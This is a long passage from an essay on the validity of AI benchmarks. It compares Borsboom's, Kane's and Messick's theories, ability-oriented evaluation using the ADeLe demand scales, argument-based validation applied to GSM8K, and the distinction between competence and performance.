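Michael Kane, whose own theory holds that the evidence required depends on the claim, replied to Borsboom's 2006 article in the same journal. Kane accepts causal interpretations that researchers can justify, but doubts that they should come first. Researchers need a theory before they can specify how an attribute produces its effects, so he calls this "one of the last steps in a research program". Without a theory, they will probably fit a standard statistical model, and the meaning of the resulting scale will depend on whichever tasks happened to be in the test. Kane adds that physicists once defined length by a metal bar in Paris, and that this was adequate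 at the time.

Borsboom can answer that Kane is talking about validation rather than validity. A test may be valid before anyone knows how it works, as thermometers were before physicists understood heat. This answer defends Borsboom's definition but does little to help someone decide whether to trust a benchmark today. Kane seems right that people can use a score responsibly without a causal theory, at least when they claim only that a model gets three-digit products right.

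Borsboom once held a view closer to Kane's, but he withdrew it in his dissertation. *Validity and Truth*, which he wrote with van Heerden and Mellenbergh, concluded that the meaning of validity depends on which theory of measurement one adopts, and that neither logic nor evidence determines the choice. Under one theory the paper examined, most or all psychological tests are invalid, while under one reading of another, every test is valid for its own "true score", the average score a person would get over endless repetitions.

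Kane also objects that the theory overlooks the social, political and ethical problems that arise when people use a test that predicts differently for different groups. Borsboom accepts that these problems matter, but denies that they are questions of validity. In one of Borsboom's examples, a medical school selects students by IQ. If two ethnic groups differ in how widely their intelligence varies, an unbiased test will predict performance differently in each. To get the best doctors, the school might have to admit people from one group at 115 and from the other at 120, which few applicants would think fair. A single cut-off would look fairer but select worse doctors. A test that predicted equally well for both groups at a single cut-off would have to be biased as a measure of intelligence. The school has to choose between selecting the best doctors, treating applicants in a way that looks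 fair and measuring intelligence without bias, and grouping all three under "validity" does not help it choose.

This is a persuasive reason to keep the questions apart, but people who use tests still have to answer all of them. Hood suggests that the two accounts complement each other, with Borsboom and colleagues explaining what it means for a test to measure something and Messick, whose theory they attack, providing methods for finding out whether it does.

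A more serious difficulty is that validity in Borsboom's sense does not come in degrees. Suppose that 10% of the variance in a benchmark's scores comes from differences in reasoning and 90%, independently, from how many of the items each model saw in training. Reasoning exists and causes variation in the scores, so the test is valid for reasoning by his definition. Yet scores would correlate with reasoning at only about 0.32. Borsboom leaves the question of how well a test measures to other parts of psychometrics. This usage is defensible, but a reader who takes "valid" to mean "good enough to rely on" would be relying on scores that mostly reflect exposure to the test items.

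### Does "reasoning" name anything in a model?

All of this assumes there is an attribute to measure. *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct, and argues that much of the confusion about validity comes from treating them as one question. A reasoning benchmark could fail because it measures reasoning badly, or because "reasoning" is a poor category for what happens inside language models.

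Borsboom expects little resistance to the claim that differences in intelligence exist. The corresponding claim about AI models is more open to dispute. Models certainly differ in their scores on reasoning benchmarks, but it doesn't follow that they differ in a single attribute that produces those scores. The rankings that Desai and colleagues compared cannot show whether such an attribute exists, because they do not separate reasoning from the effects of model size.

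Evidence from inside the networks could be more decisive. Researchers could try to suppress internal patterns like those Mondorf and colleagues found, and see which scores fell. If suppressing one set of patterns lowered a model's scores on many sorts of reasoning problem but did not affect its recall of facts, there would be a good case that something in that model deserves to be called reasoning. If each benchmark depended on different patterns, a reasoning score would be more like socio-economic status, an index that may be useful but does not measure a single attribute.

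## The case for measuring abilities rather than tasks

Researchers can seldom look inside a model for an attribute such as reasoning, so some try to infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguishes task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a specified task such as playing chess, from ability-oriented evaluation, which concerns what systems "are able to (learn to) do". Ability-oriented evaluation tests for general properties, such as inductive reasoning, that explain and predict success across many tasks.

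Hernández-Orallo thinks specialized systems need only task-based evaluation, because their purpose is clear and a tester can sample the cases that matter. Such systems often contain so much built-in knowledge that the test partly measures their designers. One could say, for example, that the research team behind the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine. A general system, by contrast, will face problems that nobody has listed, so its testers need a result that carries over to new tasks.

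Testing every task separately soon becomes impossible. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that users can combine tasks freely, for example by asking for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem. If tasks vary in six ways, with ten settings each, there are a million combinations.

### Two maze solvers that score 99%

Burden uses mazes to explain the contrast. An evaluation of the first kind, which Burden calls performance-oriented, measures the percentage of mazes a system solves, while a capability-oriented one measures something about the system itself, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. If the test is too easy, two systems may both score 99% even though one can reliably solve much larger mazes than the other.

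Suppose a designer sorts mazes into five levels by size, and two systems each solve 99% of the level 1 mazes. The designer then tests both systems on the other levels.

| Maze level | Brittle solver | Robust solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 97% |
| 3 | 1% | 91% |
| 4 | Under 1% | 76% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 50% |

The method has four steps. The tester rates the demand of each item, which here is the maze's level. The tester then runs the system and plots its success rate against demand. Next comes fitting a curve to the points:

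ln[P / (1 − P)] = s(a − d)

P is the chance of success, d is the demand, s is how steeply P falls as d rises, and a is the ability. When d equals a, the right side is zero and P is 50%. The brittle solver therefore has an ability of 2 and the robust solver an ability of 5. Finally, the tester uses the curve to predict success on new items. If the designer had skipped level 3, curves through the other four levels would still have predicted success rates there of 1% for the brittle solver and 91% for the robust one.

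The equation has the same form as the one for METR's time horizon, but uses a rating in place of human time. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare an ability to an athlete's high-jump limit. Knowing that someone can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights.

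Average scores depend on the mix of items. With equal numbers of mazes at each level, the brittle solver would average 30% and the robust solver 83%. If half the mazes were at level 1 and half at level 5, the averages would be about 50% and 75%, but the solvers' abilities would still be 2 and 5.

But the robust solver, with an ability of 5, still fails half of level 5 mazes, so it can't be trusted with them. The steepness of the curve also matters. Someone who needs 99% reliability would find the two solvers equally limited, because neither achieves it above level 1.

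### Eighteen scales

Most items make several demands at once. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, extended the method to deal with this. It uses 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge such as the natural sciences.

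The other two scales cover what makes an item harder without demanding more of any particular ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in books and tests, which matters because a model may have memorized common items. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. An item with ten additions leaves more room for slips than an item with one, even though each addition is no harder. Zhou and colleagues also recorded how hard each answer was to guess.

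A test item can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, each higher level is meant to cut the share of people who answer correctly by a factor of about ten.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on the 18 scales. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and included law school admission questions, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale themselves. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they reached after discussion averaged 0.86. Using raters who had not helped develop the scales would have made this a harder test.

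Prunty and colleagues, who also use a language model to rate items for language models, argue that this is not circular because the rater only applies written criteria that human experts devised. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. The ratings are probably not the reason, because its successes were also the easiest to predict with a predictor that didn't use them.

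To draw a curve for one scale, Zhou and colleagues kept only the items on which no other scale had a higher rating. For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural science, that left 3,785 items. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. They note that including each of the level 5 items 500 times would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability unchanged.

This independence from the mix of items is only partial. An item rated 4 for natural science may also be rated 4 for logic. If a new set of science questions needed more logic at each level, the science curve could shift even though the model knew just as much science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how the demands correlate in their collection, and they recommend adding "purer" items.

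### What the benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their developers say they measure. A good benchmark for logical reasoning, for example, should include items at many levels of logical demand and place few other demands on the test-taker.

Many benchmarks either test abilities besides the one they are meant to measure or cover too narrow a range of difficulty. A set of Chinese civil service questions that supposedly tests logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, have too narrow a range of difficulty to show where a model starts to fail. Few items in the whole collection require much spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds.

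These differences help explain why studies disagree about how well models reason. A model's ability doesn't change from one benchmark to the next, but Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and ranged from the old Babbage-002 to o1. Their knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did better on logic and quantities, and also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last finding is tentative because it relies on only about 300 items. In both families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

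### Predicting individual answers

Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which items each model would get right. Their main predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each model, they trained it on the ratings of some items and on whether the model had answered those items correctly. They compared this predictor with a second random forest, which used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a small Llama model trained on the full text of the questions.

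The table gives the chance that a predictor ranks a random item the model got right above a random item it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a predictor that uses only the model's average score. The figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
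| Llama trained on full text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word summaries | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the Llama predictor at ranking items, though the predictor that used them trained in seconds on a laptop processor, while the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings did clearly better on benchmarks the predictors had not seen. Their probabilities were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor.

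The advantage in ranking varied by model. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 for GPT-4o, while the Llama predictor scored 0.740. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, which is plausible because o1 got 84% of the collection right. Today's best models are much stronger than o1, so testing whether the advantage holds for them will require harder items.

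Microsoft's summary gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That is very close to the 2025 paper's ranking scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. If it is the same statistic, it does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right. For comparison, predicting that GPT-4o would get every item right would have been correct 71% of the time.

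### Extensions and recalibration

The scales already have other uses. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings of the same kind to choose smaller sets of test items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on the scales to study propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, cites the *Nature* version but still offers the first version of the item collection.

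Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to office work. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how much each capability mattered for their tasks. The employees rated how important each capability was, not what level of it their tasks demanded, so the scores can suggest which system to try first but not whether any system is good enough for the job. Prunty and colleagues recommend a pilot before deployment.

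Each level was meant to make success ten times rarer, but this rule was only a rough guide, so a 4 for logic and a 4 for knowledge might not be equally rare among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They took human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and had a language model estimate how the world's population would do on the same items. On the adjusted scales, current AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in other areas. The estimates depend on how well the language model represents the world's population, although the researchers checked the technique by predicting full samples from subgroups.

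### Does an ability explain anything?

The evidence in all these studies is behavioural, but the abilities are supposed to explain behaviour. Burden describes capabilities as hidden factors that cause differences in performance. Zhou and colleagues claim that their method allows "causal" explanation. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. They predict that the system will fail the item, and they explain the failure by its second ability, which is lower than the item demands.

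However, they define an ability by outcomes, as the level of demand at which a system succeeds half the time. On three-digit products, the recall model and the procedural model would have the same quantitative ability. The atypicality scale might identify a model that had memorized only common products, because that model should do worse on rare ones. Item features provide some evidence about process, as in Embretson's models of item difficulty, but the scales do not specify which operations a system must use.

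An ability score explains something only if it accounts for success on items that were not used to calculate it. Like an average over benchmarks, it cannot explain the answers it was calculated from.

The predictions in the table are only indirect evidence of this, because the random forest learns which combinations of demands go with success and does not use abilities. Zhou and colleagues report a more direct test in an appendix, using a formula that subtracts each demand from the matching ability, turns the differences into chances of success and takes a kind of average. The best version scored 0.757 at ranking items, well above guessing but below the random forest's 0.839 on familiar tasks.

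The formula's probabilities were also much less accurate. For the four-ability example, it gives about a 57% chance of success, because averaging lets the three adequate abilities partly make up for the inadequate one. Multiplying the four chances would give 7%, which fits the explanation much better. There is therefore good evidence that rated demands help predict success, but weaker evidence that 18 separate abilities produce it.

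The abilities also cover only part of Hernández-Orallo's original idea. Some items require a system to form a new concept from examples, but nearly all are single questions with fixed answers, so they show little about what a system could learn to do with practice.

### Human categories and missing features

Many of the categories behind the scales come from the study of people and may not suit machines. Burden gives the example of a dog taking a written intelligence test. The dog would score zero, partly because it cannot read, even though dogs clearly have some intelligence.

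Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by also drawing on research into animals and AI. For example, they left out working memory because they considered it uninformative about AI systems. Prunty and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Zhou's, include working memory among their 18 capabilities, so even close collaborators have not settled on a list.

Romero and colleagues consider the related worry that items that are hard for people may not be hard for AI. They reply that human and AI errors do correlate when researchers choose a good measure of difficulty, such as the size of the numbers in an addition or the time a task takes people. This is good evidence that difficulty for people is a useful guide to difficulty for AI, but it doesn't support any particular set of categories. Five of Zhou and colleagues' scales, together with guessability, predicted success on new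 benchmarks almost as well as the full set (0.742 against 0.747).

Rating an item's demands also requires an assumption about how the test-taker will solve it. Nine-digit multiplication is demanding for a person who works it out by hand, but hardly demanding for a language model that passes it to a calculator. The ratings describe what the intended process requires, so they may not apply to a system that uses another process.

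A model's success may also depend on features that no scale records. For example, language models usually receive text in chunks of several letters, which can make a simple spelling question hard. The Llama predictor had the full text of each question and could have learned from such features, but it did no better than the ratings on familiar tasks. This suggests that the scales miss little that a small model can learn from the wording, though it may have failed to learn some patterns. Predictors built from a model's internal signals might find some of them.

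More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that atypicality, volume and guessability alone predicted a good deal of the models' success, although none of them is a cognitive ability. Leaving them out barely weakened the predictor, which still scored 0.827 on familiar tasks, because atypicality and volume correlate strongly with the other demands. In this collection, items that need more logic also tend to be longer and less familiar, so it is hard to tell whether a model fails them because of the logic.

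### Specialized systems

Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, object to Hernández-Orallo's rule that specialized systems need task-oriented evaluation and general systems need ability-oriented evaluation. Many specialized systems work in changing surroundings alongside people and other machines. A delivery robot has one job, but it needs fairly general abilities to cope with a blocked path or a crowd. Testing it on that job under fixed conditions could fail to show that it lacks those abilities.

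This objection is to the rule, not to ability-oriented evaluation, which Meertens and colleagues want to use more widely. Hernández-Orallo had also allowed for a gradual scale from specific to general classes of tasks. The rule can fail in the other direction too. A shop that uses a general language model only to multiply three-digit numbers can simply test it on that task.

Meertens and colleagues also describe a finding that complicates comparing abilities with demands one by one. In a test of warehouse robots, researchers varied how precisely the robots knew where boxes were and how much they could tell about their own faults. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient, whereas in the maze example a higher ability can only help. Predicting how well the robots would work together requires knowing how their abilities interact, which separate scores do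 not show.

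## The case for letting the claim decide what evidence is needed

Supporters of each view described so far favour one kind of claim about capabilities, whether about results, processes, causes or abilities. Most specialists in educational testing instead hold that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, not to a test, and that each interpretation needs its own evidence. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, calls this the dominant position and gives the example of 20 questions on statistical hypothesis testing. A lecturer who uses the scores to grade a course needs to show little more than that the questions match the course content, but a university that treats the same scores as a sign of statistical aptitude needs much stronger evidence.

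### Messick's unified theory

Testers used to recognize three types of validity. Content validity concerned whether the items covered the subject, criterion validity whether the scores predicted some outside standard, and construct validity whether the scores reflected an attribute that nobody can observe directly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick objected to treating these as separate types that could substitute for one another. In his unified theory, evidence about content and prediction is part of a single case for what the scores mean.

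A test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low. But if a college uses the scores to predict performance that also depends on reading, Messick considers the effect of reading relevant.

Messick lists six aspects of validity, which resemble the five sources of evidence in the 2014 *Standards*. The substantive aspect concerns the processes behind people's responses and builds on Embretson's idea of construct representation. It requires a theory of the operations that the items call for and evidence that test-takers carry them out, so an expert's opinion that an item requires reasoning is not enough.

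Messick allows a tester to leave out a kind of evidence for a particular interpretation, but the tester has to defend the omission.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this idea into a procedure. He complained that the literature explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing among them, which encouraged testers to collect whatever was convenient. He proposed that testers first write down each step from the score to the final conclusion or decision, along with its assumptions, and then test the most doubtful ones.

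In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which need a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the relevant algebra, and that the pass mark separates students who are ready from those who are not. More evidence that calculus requires algebra would add little, since most calculus problems are hard even to write down without algebra. The pass mark deserves more attention. The college also makes assumptions it may not have noticed, such as that the remedial course works.

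Some steps depend on others. If the test turned out to measure reading more than algebra, the college would also have to doubt its conclusions about readiness for calculus. But if the test failed to predict success in calculus because the calculus teacher also taught the necessary algebra, it could still be a good test of algebra.

The same analysis applies to a language model's score. Suppose a model gets 95% of a word-problem benchmark right, and a school wants to use the model to mark homework. The school has to assume that the model would do as well on similar problems (generalization), that it would do as well on the school's own homework, which includes diagrams and untidy handwriting (extrapolation), and that 95% is good enough for marking (decision).

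The decision could be a mistake even if the other two assumptions are true. Suppose the pupils get 800 of 1,000 answers right, and the model marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own. If the model's errors are unrelated to the pupils' errors and never match them, it will mark 240 answers wrong, and 40 of those answers, or one in six, will actually be right. The school can discover this without knowing how the model solves problems.

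Kane's procedure is only as good as its list of assumptions. Messick points out that a later version of the algebra example listed seven assumptions but none about the use of a total score. A total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, even if calculus requires all of them. Messick therefore recommends checking any such argument against the six aspects.

### One benchmark and three claims

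The *Standards* recommend an argument-based approach, according to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*, which compares arguments organized by Kane's chain of inferences with arguments organized by the five sources of evidence. The table below uses the five sources. It applies them to GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems, under three claims about a model:

- The results claim: it answers such problems correctly.
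- The ability claim: it has mathematical problem-solving ability.
- The inference claim: it solves such problems by valid inference.

| Source of evidence | Results claim | Ability claim | Inference claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A representative sample of new grade-school word problems | Problems from many areas of mathematics, in several formats and at many levels of difficulty | Problems on which likely shortcuts give wrong answers |
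| Response processes | None directly, though a check for leaked answers helps | Enough to rule out rival explanations, such as recall | Essential: evidence that the model's steps are valid and produce its answers |
| Internal structure | Similar scores on different samples, and no type of problem on which the model usually fails | Relations among the items that justify a single total | Errors that fit the proposed steps, such as more errors on longer problems |
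| Relations to other variables | Success on the problems that users will actually set | Strong relations with other mathematics tests and weaker ones with tests of, say, factual recall | Helpful but insufficient, since models can succeed on related tests in other ways |
| Consequences | Whether users suffer from errors that the test failed to detect | Whether people rely on the model for mathematics that the test left out | Whether people trust the model's reasoning when it is unsound |

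One problem illustrates the evidence that the inference claim needs. A farmer has 30 animals, all hens or cows, with 74 legs between them. How many are cows? If all 30 were hens, there would be 60 legs. Each cow has two more legs than a hen, so the other 14 legs mean there are seven cows. A model might instead have learned to halve the larger number and subtract the smaller one, and 37 − 30 is also 7. This rule works for every problem of this kind about hens and cows, so testing the model on more of them would not reveal that it uses the rule.

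A tester could change the problem to 30 pieces of furniture, all three-legged stools or four-legged tables, with 97 legs between them. The correct answer is seven tables, but the rule gives 18.5. A model that had worked out the rule from the number of legs on each animal would not use it here. Failure on the new problem would count heavily against the inference claim. Success would rule out this shortcut but not others, so the tester would have to vary the problems in several ways or examine the network itself.

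### Leaked items, guesses, calculators and odd methods

For the results claim, leaked items matter only because they make the sample unrepresentative, as on SWE-bench Verified. A tester can replace them with new problems and measure the difference. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because the original questions had leaked. For the ability claim, leaked items cause what Messick calls "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when a musician has already practised the piece chosen for a sight-reading test. For the inference claim, a right answer to a leaked item is hardly evidence, even if the model could have solved the problem from scratch.

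Lucky guesses are rare on GSM8K because the model has to supply a number. Suppose a designer turns the problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, and a model solves 80% of them and guesses the rest. It should score 85%. That score is accurate for a user who will also offer four options, but too high for a user who will not. A tester interested in mathematical ability should correct for the guessing. About 6% of the right answers would be guesses, so the inference claim is false of them, though it may be true of the other 94%.

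Giving a model a calculator doesn't undermine the results claim if users will have one too. Whether it undermines the ability claim depends on whether arithmetic is part of the ability. GSM8K's creators thought arithmetic might distract from what they wanted to measure, and gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would go further and let models answer with an expression such as (74 − 60) / 2, which the scoring program would evaluate. This would also suit the inference claim if that claim is about choosing the steps rather than carrying them out.

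An unusual but sound method can satisfy all three claims. A model could solve the farm problem by trying every number of cows from 0 to 30 and keeping the only one that gives 74 legs. This method is valid because it covers every possibility. It could be a weakness under the ability claim, since it becomes impractical when there are too many possibilities. It would count against the inference claim only if "valid" meant "the way people do it".

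Messick warns that people can disagree about what is irrelevant to a construct. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader construct, "mathematical power".

### Criteria and constructs

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the same principle to AI evaluation. They first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. They then ask whether the researchers measured what the claim is about. If not, they ask whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through a construct that connects the two.

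Suppose a model does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might claim that it will also do well on linear algebra questions from a textbook. This claim is about a criterion, and evidence that Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores would support it, even if nobody knew what the Olympiad problems measured. The claim that the model reasons as well as a human expert is about a construct. It needs much more evidence, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

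They also consider GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim they examine is that a model can answer questions of this kind. Experts wrote the questions and outscored non-experts on them, which is some evidence that the questions test specialized knowledge. However, the set may leave out some topics, and its creators had not compared it with other multiple-choice science tests. The broadest claim, that AI has general reasoning abilities that transfer beyond current human specialization, is far removed from anything GPQA measures.

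Salaudeen and colleagues argue that even an imperfect test can support narrower claims, though critics often discard a benchmark for failing to measure reasoning. They side with theorists who reject Messick's attempt to unite all evidence under construct validity, arguing that it undervalues tests that are merely useful. For claims only about prediction, their approach is simpler than Messick's and usually leads to the same checks.

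It is less helpful for the inference claim. Its five forms of validity are content, criterion, construct, external and consequential, and response processes have no separate category. It divides construct validity into the structure of the scores and how the scores relate to other measures. These could provide indirect evidence about a process, for example if scores were unrelated to memorization. But correlations across models are weak evidence of how any one model works, so a tester who wants to defend the inference claim should add Messick's substantive aspect to the five.

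### From research tool to model of the mind

Lin developed a dual-validity framework for psychologists who use language models. It combines psychometrics, which is about what a score means, with causal inference, which is about what an experiment can show. Researchers often need both, because they change a prompt and treat the difference in a model's answers as a psychological effect. In one study Lin describes, raising a product's price from $5 to $8 made a model respond as if competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. As a result, its simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose.

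The burden of evidence increases over four uses of a model. Take a study of anxiety:

1. As a research tool, a model might label diary entries as anxious or calm. It has to label them accurately, and small changes to the prompt should make little difference.
2. In behavioural characterization, researchers describe how the model itself responds. If they say that it gives anxious answers, they need evidence that "anxious" is a suitable description.
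3. In human simulation, the model stands in for a group of people. Its answers have to match that group's answers, and still match them when researchers change the wording or format.
4. In cognitive modelling, researchers use the model to explain how people think. They need evidence that its internal processes resemble or otherwise shed light on human ones.

Many studies fail early because their measurements are unreliable. Relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that some models seemed to have. Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict anything else. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, or about 0.63.

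Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases in which a model produces its answers by a different process from the one assumed in interpreting its score. LLaMA2-70B beat both people and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing social blunders, in which the right answer was usually that a character had not known something. When researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model failed to adjust, because it had been answering that the character didn't know almost regardless of the story.

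Under Lin's definition, whether substitution is a fault depends on how the score is interpreted. If a company wants to know how many of the original questions the model gets right, the bias toward ignorance does not make the score wrong.

Lin gives next-token prediction, in which a model produces text one piece at a time, as an example of the substituted process. This example is weak support for an argument about mathematics, because next-token prediction describes the form of a model's output and much of its training, but not what the network computes to choose each token. The multiplication network that Bai and colleagues studied also produced its answers one token at a time, and it followed the outline of long multiplication. The evidence about LLaMA2-70B is much stronger because it concerns particular answers.

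The inference claim also has no obvious place among the four uses. Like cognitive modelling, it concerns process, but it does not imply that the process is human-like. Lin's "computational analog" may help. This is a version of a psychological construct that plays the same role in a theory but allows a different mechanism. For word problems, the analog could be any method that derives the answer from the facts given in the question.

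### How far practice falls short

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that benchmark developers rarely provide this much evidence. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed them.

About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, even by the reviewers' generous standard, which counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the results with a similar benchmark, and about a third with human performance.

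Many benchmarks would not even support a results claim. Random sampling is the simplest way to make items representative, but only 17% of the benchmarks used it at all. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of 200 items, scores of 85% and 80% differ by about 1.3 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

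These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had published elsewhere.

There is some evidence that the problems continue. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI and found broad agreement that reporting is still weak. Developers often publish only total scores, so no one else can check for leaked items or shortcuts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also publish the model's answer to every item. To show that this is feasible, it presents a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

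### Can authors escape by choosing a weak claim?

If the claim determines what evidence is needed, authors can avoid hard work by claiming very little. A company could name a benchmark after reasoning, state in the small print that the scores show only accuracy on its items, and let readers draw the larger conclusion. Kane's approach seems to permit this, since he allows testers to narrow an interpretation to fit the data. Kane also quotes an earlier warning from Messick that flexible standards would encourage testers to rely on just one kind of evidence.

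The usual reply is that a weak claim supports only weak conclusions. Kane's example is a reading test that could be interpreted as measuring intelligence, verbal aptitude, reading comprehension or skill at answering questions about passages. The last interpretation is the most solid but perhaps the least interesting. A company that claims only accuracy on word problems has given no reason to trust its model with an engineering calculation. Anyone who wants to use the score for that purpose has to supply and defend the missing steps in the argument.

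Messick also replies that the name of a construct carries implications of its own. People act on words such as "intelligence" and "competence", so a tester who uses them has to show that the scores justify those implications. On this view, a benchmark's title and the press release about it are part of the claim, and the small print cannot cancel what they imply.

These replies defend the theory well but work less well in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the people who measure a model's performance are often not the people who make claims about it. They note that the EU's AI Act treats benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk. Officials may therefore rely on an interpretation that a benchmark's creators never defended. Bean and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in GSM8K. They judge the benchmark generally valid for performance on grade-school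 mathematics questions, but want a clearer account of how its creators get from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

A more serious limitation is that the theory does not determine what kind of claim a phrase expresses. Two people could accept everything in the table above and still disagree about whether "can solve mathematical problems" is a results claim or an inference claim. Borsboom's causal theory is stricter, because it always requires the attribute to cause the scores. But Hathcoat observes that someone who follows Kane can also adopt Borsboom's interpretation, as one of several that a score might support. Anyone who says that a benchmark measures reasoning would then have to show that differences in reasoning cause differences in the scores, but a school that only wants its homework marked would not need to show this.

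## What success and failure show about competence

A benchmark score records what a model did on one occasion, with one set of prompts and one computing budget, but people who read the score usually want to know what the model can do. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies the terms to AI, using competence to mean having a capability and performance to mean successfully showing it. A model may therefore fail a test of something it can do.

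### Speakers, infants and a chimpanzee

Native speakers of English sometimes say "swimmed", and most of them struggle with "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died." That sentence follows the ordinary rules for relative clauses, but readers get lost because their working memory is limited. With pencil and paper, they can work out who bit whom. Pencil and paper would not help an English speaker who knows no Mandarin to understand a Mandarin sentence, because that speaker lacks knowledge of the language rather than working memory.

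Psychologists use the distinction to compare different kinds of minds. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but who may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects resting on a surface or floating in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along, though staring is fairly indirect evidence of knowledge.

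Chimpanzees that grow up near people do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Signing does not depend on the vocal tract, so this failure was better evidence that Nim lacked the competence for language than a failure to speak would have been.

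### Three rules for fair comparisons

In 2020 Firestone proposed three rules for comparing people and machines with the same care, and illustrated each with an experiment on networks that classify images.

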